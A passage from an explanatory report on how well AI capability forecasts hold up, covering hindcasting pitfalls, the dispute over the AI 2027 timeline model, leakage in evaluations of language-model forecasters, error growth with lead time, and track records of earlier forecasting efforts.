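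Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and forecast the third, and so on. Each fit used more data than the last but none from the period being forecast, a design called an expanding window.

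The team compared six methods. The one-step methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's benchmark score directly from its training compute or release date. The two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that into a score. The team tried two measures of general ability, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is the single number that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. Elo is a chess-style rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

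The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points. (It is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than an ordinary average does.)

| Starting from | One step | Two steps, through Elo | Two steps, through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step helped when the method started from the release date, but starting from compute and going through Elo gave the worst result of all. When Pimpale and colleagues tested four predictors on all the models, release date did worst, probably because companies also keep releasing small, weak ones. Among record-setting models, though, the date reflects everything that improves over time, including compute and training methods.

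The ranking of the six methods is uncertain. Only a few models in each period were among the best, and some of the test periods lasted just two months. The team acknowledges that it therefore has little evidence about longer lead times. The comparison also ranks the methods against one another but not against a forecast of "no change", so it doesn't show how much skill any of them had. The data also differed slightly from what a forecaster would have had at the time. For example, Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so a rating looked up later can reflect votes from comparisons with newer models.

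The team then made live forecasts with the method that uses release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict benchmark scores. They chose it, although it had come second in the test, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models, while many benchmark scores and compute figures were not. One forecast was that by January 2026 an AI agent with a simple set-up would score 54% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents, whose developers work hard on tools, prompts and repeated attempts, would score 87%.

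The best results in early 2026 were near 81%, about 6 points below the forecast. That error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the hindcast, even though the lead time was much longer and the benchmark was of a different kind. The best agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when the team made its forecast, had scored 62.2%, so a forecast of no change would have been about 19 points too low.

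The score was surprisingly lower than forecast, because the team had warned that its forecast might be too low. Its data came mostly from models that had improved through larger training runs, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also gain a lot by reasoning for longer before answering. The benchmark itself may explain the lower score. The method assumed that scores could rise to 100%, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The team may have forecast the models' ability well and overestimated the highest achievable score, or it may have been too optimistic about both, and one score isn't enough to tell which.

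Ho and colleagues held back data in a similar way for the Epoch Capabilities Index. They projected the trend in the best models' scores forward from the start of September 2024 and compared the projection with the following year's scores. The forecast was slightly too low, which they attributed to the spread of reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

They chose that date because it was the hardest available, with reasoning models about to appear. A small error over that period is better evidence than a small error over a quiet year, but the test still covers only one starting date and one outcome. The scores may also include information from after the starting date, because the method estimates all models' capabilities and all benchmarks' difficulties together. A result from 2025 can therefore change the score of a model from 2023. A clean hindcast would have to stop the trend line at September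 2024 and recalculate every score from the results available then.

### "It would have worked before, so trust it now"

People usually run a hindcast in order to make an argument about the future. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The method used only data as they stood at the past dates.
2. Nobody chose the method because of how things turned out.
3. The test covered enough independent periods.
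4. Whatever drove the past trend will keep working in the same way.
5. Therefore, the method's future errors will be about as large as its past ones.

A test on past data can rely on information that forecasters didn't have at the time, even when every number is correctly dated. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A trading strategy tested on those databases can avoid Enron in 2000 by using numbers that no trader had then. Revised benchmark scores cause a milder form of the same problem.

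Hindsight in choosing the method is harder to spot, because it leaves no trace in the data. Suppose a hundred people each invent a worthless rule that has an even chance of being right in any given year. After five years, about three of the rules will have been right every time. If only those three people publish, each can show a perfect hindcast that used no future data. The same thing happens when a single researcher tries many curves and reports the best one. It also affects Pimpale and colleagues' results a little, because the lowest of their six errors is partly the lowest by luck and so probably understates that method's future errors. The usual protection is to choose the method on one set of dates and score it on another.

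AI has very few independent periods on which to test a forecasting method. METR's record goes back to 2019, which leaves room for only three two-year periods that don't overlap. A method that works half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. Starting a new forecast every month would produce dozens of results, but neighbouring ones would cover nearly the same period. Older technologies with decades of data allow much better tests.

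More past data can't show whether the trend will keep its present drivers, only how well a method handled earlier changes, if there were any. Ho and colleagues found a likely change in April 2024 when they fitted two straight lines to the best models' capability scores. The scores rose by 0.352 units a year before that month and by 0.689 afterwards. A method that had passed every hindcast up to then would have predicted about half of the next year's progress.

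It is also hard to tell when such a change has happened. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data in which they knew whether progress had sped up. When the speed of progress doubled, the detector usually picked up the change within two or three months, given a moderate amount of noise. But when nothing had changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who abandons a trend whenever the detector reports an acceleration will therefore often abandon one that still holds.

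A failed hindcast is therefore more informative than a successful one. Success supports a forecast only if all four premises hold. If a method can't reproduce the past even with hindsight, it contains either a mistake or an assumption that the future will be different, and its makers should be able to say which.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

Both explanations came up in an argument about the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario came with a model that forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model starts with an 80% task horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. One of the two main forecasters put that length at a month and a half, and the other put it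 at ten years.

They gave a little under half of the probability to exponential growth, in which the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) months

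As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The curve therefore predicts an infinite task horizon in under four years.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon. Starting from a nanosecond gives the same date as starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters answered in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable. That is a sensible way to use the curve, but it makes the answer depend heavily on the length of the current doubling and the 10%, both of which the data barely constrain.

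titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it matched earlier years. This is not a hindcast, since it uses settings that the forecasters chose in 2025. It is closer to checking a fit, and a reasonable model ought to find it easier. This one did badly. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up one part of it, the improvement of algorithms, by only 3% to 30%. Once titotal included this speed-up, the superexponential curve also missed the measured horizons of past models.

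The cause was a bug. The model has a multiplier for how much AI tools speed up research, which rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. The code used the geometric mean of these two values, 3.06, as the halfway value. The forecasters had meant to take the geometric mean of only the part above 1, the speed-up itself, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a halfway multiplier of 1.87. The bug made research accelerate too early. When titotal ran the model backwards, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

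Fixing the bug pushed back the model's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. This fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller changes by the team together moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, but the AI Futures Project attributed that largely to luck, because it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. "Had we tested it, we would have noticed and fixed the bug," it wrote.

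Even a good match with the past would not have made the forecast right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible if there is a reason to ignore some of the data. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. This spread is unsurprising with only 11 data points, and the AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

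The disagreement is mainly over how to forecast when more than one curve fits the data. The AI Futures Project relies on an argument about where the trend must end. A system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is plausible, but a forecast about 2027 depends on when that faster growth begins, and the argument gives very little indication of the timing. The forecasters concede that growth could stay exponential for many years before it speeds up.

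They also think people should not give checks against the past too much weight, because the data are few and noisy, and the trend could change. *AI 2027* assumed that horizons had begun to double faster in 2024, so a model built on that assumption should fit earlier data badly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly argues that titotal demands too close a match with the past in several places.

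The forecasters are right that a poor fit to 2020 doesn't refute a model of a trend that changed in 2024. But the check is useless if a good fit counts in a model's favour and a poor one never counts against it. They should say beforehand which period the model has to match and how large a miss would make them change it. For a model of the faster trend, that period would start in 2024, which leaves very little data.

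A natural baseline for the AI Futures Project's model would be to extend METR's seven-month trend and admit a wide range of error. titotal calculates that this puts the superhuman coder in 2031 or 2035, depending on which forecaster's required horizon one uses. A more complicated model should forecast better than the simple trend to justify its extra parameters, and neither side showed that this one did. The AI Futures Project defends its model by saying that the alternative is "vibes", and that modelling plus vibes is better than vibes alone, but extending the trend is another alternative.

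The first live result didn't settle which trend was right either. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes at its release in February, a seven-month doubling time predicts 26 minutes and a 4.5-month one predicts 34, so the result matches the slower trend. But the forecasting model starts from 1 April, when the team published it. From that date, the two rates predict 23 and 29 minutes, and the result is halfway between them. Over a few months, the choice of starting date can matter as much as the difference between the forecasts.

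### Language models that already know the answer

Researchers now also test language models as forecasters by asking them for the probabilities of events. Because waiting for new events is slow, they often use past events and try to restrict the model to information available beforehand. Some of these studies have claimed that language models forecast as well as people. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily information about the outcomes can still reach the model.

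Sometimes the fact that a question has already resolved reveals its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which would have been in 2026, and a researcher uses the question in a test in 2025. If the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no, so a model given the test date can answer correctly without any information about her health. The team found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

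Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be even worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. The data set it comes from also includes altered questions with the opposite answer, which should help. Even so, simple classifiers could correctly predict more than 80% of its yes-or-no answers from superficial cues in the questions.

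Search engines also leak information from after the forecast date. Many language-model forecasters look up news before they answer, so researchers limit the search to pages from before that date. But websites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only results from before that month. They got a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize.

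A search engine can reveal information about the future even when every page it returns is old, because it ranks those pages with today's software. A search for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, though few people outside China had any reason to look for it until the pandemic. Such results give a forecasting model a strong hint about which facts will turn out to be important, even if they don't show that there will be a pandemic.

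A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff date, which developers publish as a guide for users and don't guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This isn't conclusive, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the answer could have been a guess. But a test that starts the day after the stated cutoff may include events covered in the training data, so the researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months.

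Training data can also contain other people's forecasts. In May 2023, people on the prediction site Manifold began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has seen their odds can match the accuracy of human forecasters by copying those odds. A live forecaster could read the odds too, so the model isn't using information from the future, but copying undermines the claim that it can forecast as well as people by itself.

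Even with no leaks, a gambler can get the best score in a test. Imagine a hundred questions about American politics that all depend on who wins an election. Each candidate has an even chance, so the hundred questions amount to a single coin toss. A well-calibrated forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question with 0% or 100% to match, and scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1, the worst possible. If ten gamblers pick at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them will come top with a perfect score.

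Some of these problems have remedies. Researchers can use only questions whose answer would have been known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be, which excludes questions like the one about the Queen's hundredth birthday. They can save copies of web pages as they appear and let the model search those with simple word matching, though this makes the searches worse. Filtering out pages that mention later events can make the forecaster look better than it would have been, because the original version of such a page may have pointed to the wrong answer. These measures also reduce the number of usable questions, which is often already small.

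Human forecasters have the same problem, and they have no cutoff date. Anyone who tests a method in 2026 on data from 2023 knows that reasoning models arrived in between, and can't forget this when choosing which curve to use. They can instead publish the method, its code and the dates on which they will score it, and then run it unchanged on data that didn't exist when they published it.

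## How error grows with lead time

Even if a trend never changes, forecasts based on it get worse as they reach further ahead. One reason is that each year brings shocks, such as a shortage or an invention, whose effects last and add up. Another is that the forecaster must estimate the growth rate from a limited number of past years, and a mistake in that rate makes the forecast more wrong with each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how much each source adds to the error and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies.

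### Deriving the error formula

Technologies tend to get cheaper by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond therefore work with the logarithm of the cost, which falls in a straight line when the percentage is steady. In their model, the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, the growth rate, plus a random shock. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance *K*², so *K* is the size of a typical shock. The forecaster estimates the growth rate by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, then extends the line *τ* years ahead from the latest cost.

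1. The forecast misses every shock that arrives during the *τ* years. The variances of independent shocks add, so together these shocks contribute *τK*² to the expected squared error.
2. The estimated growth rate is an average of *m* changes, each with its own shock, so the variance of the estimate is *K*²/*m*.
3. The forecast applies that rate for *τ* years, which multiplies the mistake by *τ* and its square by *τ*². This contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*.
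4. The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions add:

expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The table shows this for a forecaster with five past changes to learn from. Squared errors are in units of *K*², and typical errors in units of *K*.

| Lead time (years) | From shocks | From the growth rate | Total squared error | Typical error |
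|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 |

The two contributions are equal when the lead time equals the number of past years. At much shorter lead times, shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the lead time. At much longer lead times, the misjudged growth rate causes most of the error, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the lead time. More history reduces only the growth-rate part. With 16 past changes, the total at 20 years would be 45 instead of 100, but it could not fall below 20 however long the history.

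The forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same few years. Relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is multiplied by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five past changes and close to 1 for a long record.

### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records, for products ranging from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. They stepped through each remaining record year by year, fitted the trend to the latest five changes, and forecast the cost in every later year. This allowed 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them with lead times of up to 20 years.

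The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks aren't independent and an unusually good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose a value of 0.63 because it made the predictions closely match the errors at almost every lead time. The value estimated from the individual cost records was nearer 0.25, which gave predicted errors that were too small. The test is therefore better evidence for how the errors grow with lead time than for how large they are.

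The 6,391 hindcasts overlap heavily and most come from the longest records, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlaps by running the same procedure on thousands of simulated data sets. Their choice of technologies is harder to correct for. They used each full record to decide which technologies were improving, and they dropped some, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so this is a form of leakage that may make trend forecasts look better than they were.

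Even with this selection, progress at lead times beyond 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

Knowing more about a technology doesn't necessarily make forecasts much more accurate. *Wright's law* predicts a technology's cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

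The formula can be used to attach a realistic range to a forecast. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% per year over 33 years, and extending that trend gave a fall of about 80% between 2013 and 2030. Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The right error range for a forecast about AI is less clear. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the fastest in the set was DNA sequencing, which became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Even on METR's slowest estimate, the task horizon has grown faster than that, so its growth rate is outside those Farmer and Lafond tested.

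### Three growth rates for the task horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for the task horizon of 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The 2019 figure relies on version 1.0 scores for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest. A forecaster in early 2026 could have defended any of the three doubling times.

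The table applies each rate to a task horizon of 12 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the time until the task horizon reaches 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The calculations use METR's unrounded doubling times.

| Doubling time | After 1 year (hours) | After 2 years (hours) | After 3 years (hours) | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
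| 89 days | 209 | 3,600 | 63,000 | 11 |
| 131 days | 83 | 570 | 4,000 | 16 |
| 196 days | 43 | 160 | 570 | 25 |
| **Largest ÷ smallest** | 4.8 | 23 | 110 | 2.2 |

The slowest trend predicts that in three years a model will complete half of all tasks that take a person three to four months, while the fastest predicts that it will complete half of those that take thirty years. Even the middle trend is uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for that trend's doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. The two ends of that interval give predictions that differ elevenfold after three years.

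An error in the starting level is much less harmful, because it doesn't grow with lead time. If Opus 4.6's true task horizon was 7 hours instead of 12, every prediction in the table would be too high by the same 71%, whether for next year or for 2029. The month-long task horizon would arrive two to five months later than predicted.

### Why dates can look more accurate than levels

The same three trends disagree 110-fold about the level in three years but only by a factor of 2.2 about when the task horizon will reach a working month. This is because the doubling time *d* enters the two calculations differently:

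level after time *t* = starting level × 2^(*t*/*d*)

time to reach a target = *d* × log₂(target/starting level)

In the first line, *d* is in the exponent, so an error in *d* multiplies the level by a further factor every year. In the second, doubling *d* only doubles the wait. Disagreement about dates therefore grows in proportion to distance. For a target of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the fastest and slowest trends are 26 months apart instead of 13.

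A forecaster can therefore make the same forecast sound good or bad by choosing whether to report the error in level or in time. On the 89-day trend, a level that is too low by a factor of five is only about seven months behind schedule. For something that grows slowly, the error in level sounds smaller. If a country's electricity demand grows by 3% a year and a forecast is 10% too high, demand will reach the predicted level more than three years late.

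When a quantity stops growing before reaching the forecast value, the date error can be infinite. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was only about 6 points too high. But if faulty questions limit the highest achievable score to about 84%, no agent will ever honestly score 87%.

The right measure depends on the decision. A government deciding when a safety rule must be ready needs the date, and a company deciding how many chips to buy for 2029 needs the level. Evidence that forecasters get one right doesn't necessarily mean they get the other right.

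### When the growth rate itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the true growth rate stays the same. A *change of regime* breaks that assumption. This might happen if developers find a new way to train models, or if they run short of a resource, for example money, data or electricity. If the yearly growth rate changes by *δ* just after the forecast, this adds *δτ* to the error and *δ*²*τ*² to its square. The squared term grows with lead time in the same way as the one for a misjudged rate, but it isn't divided by *m*, so a longer record doesn't reduce it.

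Farmer and Lafond's measured errors reflect some regime changes, because their hindcasts spanned several. They concluded that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring for chemicals and consumer goods, but it is not an estimate of how often to expect breaks in AI.

The possibility of a break also makes it harder to decide how much history to use. If the growth rate never changed, a forecaster who used only the last two years of METR's data would have an expected squared error 75% larger at a lead time of three years than one who used the full record of about seven years. If the rate changed in 2024, including the older years would bias the estimate towards the old rate. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts for their technologies kept improving as they used more past years, up to 16. The results were much the same up to 35 years, though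 only five technologies had records that long. Forecasters of AI can't assume that more history is better, and their choice between METR's three doubling times depends largely on whether they think there was a break.

In early 2026, a METR researcher judged their software engineering forecasts for the year much too conservative only a month after making them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied a task horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

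Assuming that the faster pace is permanent would be just as risky. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. The post accepts that the speed-up is real but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and can't keep expanding it so fast once it takes up a sizable share of their spending on computing.

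### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

No record of resolved AI forecasts is long enough to show how error changes over decades, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists about world politics in 1988 and 1997, and could not score the last of their answers until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

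Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two baselines. The "no change" baseline gives every event a probability of 0%. The base-rate baseline gives every event the frequency actually observed for that lead time, which nobody could have known in advance.

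| Subject and lead time | Events that happened | No change | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
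| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's error grew with lead time, but skill followed a different pattern. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had no skill over the base-rate rule at five years, then about 0.67 at ten and 0.5 at 25. So few countries had acquired nuclear weapons after five years that there was almost nothing to predict. On borders, skill stayed at about 0.33 for ten years and then fell to roughly 0.12, and specialists did no better than generalists at any lead time. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), likewise found that decision-makers should have preferred the specialists' nuclear forecasts whatever probability they required before acting, but that this wasn't true for borders.

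Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. A steady risk of 10% every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower probabilities for longer periods than compounding implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied values.

The nuclear results depend on only three events, the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock's team also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and concedes that this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

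The study therefore shows that some 25-year forecasts can beat a demanding baseline. It can't show how common such forecasts are, and its findings may not apply to AI capabilities, which change quickly.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Several researchers have gone back to old technology forecasts and counted how many came true. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020, taken from five sets of writings published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles.

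That looks impressive for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead, but several of the study's choices help to raise the score:

- Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade.
- They counted technologies that writers predicted but not those that writers failed to predict. They call this perhaps the study's most profound limitation.
- A technology needed only to exist somewhere in the world, even as an experimental system, and could have arrived at any time up to 2020.
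- There was no baseline. Some of the statements may have been safe bets in the 1990s.

Kott and Perconti's rewording of the forecasts could work in the other direction. The original writers often hedged, for example by saying that a technology was possible if research went well, but the rewording turned these statements into flat predictions. This makes them easier to grade but removes the stated uncertainty, so the study can't test the writers' calibration.

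Other studies give very different numbers. Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti summarize, found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at lead times up to ten years and only 14% beyond that. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring rule. Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. If someone in 1995 forecast a guided mortar round for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye's team would count it as a failure because the round came 15 years early and their rule allows seven and a half.

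Kott and Perconti also describe two older sets of forecasts:

- Of 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981, 13 had turned out as predicted by 2011. Half were predictions that something would not happen. Someone tossing a coin for each would do this well about 5% of the time.
- Among forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Richard Albright, who studied them, suggested that computing had steady trends that people could already see in 1967.

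Albright's explanation would be a reason to trust forecasts about AI if trends in AI are equally steady. But it is based on one set of forecasts, and Albright proposed it after the results were known.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews this literature, including Kott and Perconti's study, and concludes that it is hard to learn much from it. Most old forecasts have no probabilities and no baseline, and many are too vague to grade. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters also often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts to improve on this literature, but found it difficult to learn from for some of the same reasons.

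### The lead time at which skill disappears

A forecasting method may stop being more accurate than a baseline at some lead time. Its skill is then zero, and anyone who needs to look further ahead might as well use the baseline. Skill doesn't have to fall steadily towards zero as the method's errors grow, because the baseline's errors grow too.

Farmer and Lafond's model shows this clearly. If costs follow a steady trend with a yearly growth rate *μ*, the expected squared errors are:

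trend forecast: *K*²*τ* + *K*²*τ*²/*m*

"no change": *K*²*τ* + *μ*²*τ*²

For solar modules, *μ* is about −0.10, *K* is 0.15 and *m* is 33. The trend forecast's typical error is more than three times as large at ten years as at one year, but its skill over "no change" rises from 0.29 to 0.76. That skill never disappears as long as the trend holds, but a change of regime can eliminate it.

A claim that forecasts are useful up to a certain lead time means little unless it names the baseline they are compared with. "The trend continues" is harder to beat than "no change". Someone who knows which AI models are about to come out may well beat the trend for the next six months, but that knowledge is nearly useless for a forecast five years ahead. Forecasters' advantage over the trend could therefore disappear within a year or two, while their advantage over "no change" is still growing.

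Tetlock's team fitted a curve to the border forecasts and projected that the forecasters would do no better than 50–50 guessing at a lead time of just over 50 years. A 50% guess always scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when events are rare. At 25 years, the base-rate rule scored 0.17 and the forecasters did only slightly better, at 0.15. Their advantage over that rule could disappear well before 50 years. The projection also rests on only three lead times.

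The lead time at which forecasts lose their skill has to be found separately for each quantity, because it depends on how steady the growth is, how large the shocks are and how often the trend changes. Solar modules became over 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years with no lasting trend, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat at any lead time. Tetlock's specialists had plenty of skill on nuclear weapons at 25 years, but experts asked in the same way had little left on borders.

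AI forecasts cover quantities that behave differently. A benchmark score has a ceiling, revenue depends on customers and prices, and electricity demand depends on how fast companies can build. To find the lead time at which forecasts of any of these stop beating a simple baseline, we need forecasts with known outcomes at both shorter and longer lead times. The task horizon record covers only about seven years, which is still too short to test whether a ten-year forecast would beat even a forecast of no change.

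## Capability forecasts one to three years ahead

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI capabilities one to three years ahead, and many of the outcomes are now known. The best-known results fit the usual summary that forecasters underestimate AI, but some groups came close and others expected too much.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, so the shortest lead time was nine to eleven months. The table gives the first year's results, from *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022).

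| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered the actual MATH and MMLU results very unlikely. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, but a model reached that level three years early.

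Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used software without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Timing also made the miss look worse. The 50.3% came from the model Minerva, whose developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If they had published a day later, the outcome would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, the benchmark score on a single date is a noisy test of a forecast.

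Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with those on Metaculus. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU outcome was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonable on MATH but again far too low on MMLU, although Steinhardt had warned publicly that combining two existing models would already beat their median.

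The contest's rules also affected this result. The team that scored 69.6% had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because the team had trained it on data the rules excluded.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the contest as showing that AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) both systematically underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is weaker than this suggests. Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from experts in the first year and judged, mostly from conversations, that they would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. The experts who recorded forecasts in 2022 seemed to do fairly well. Steinhardt suspects that they tried harder than people do in casual conversation, and that experts who volunteer forecasts are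 more likely to be right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

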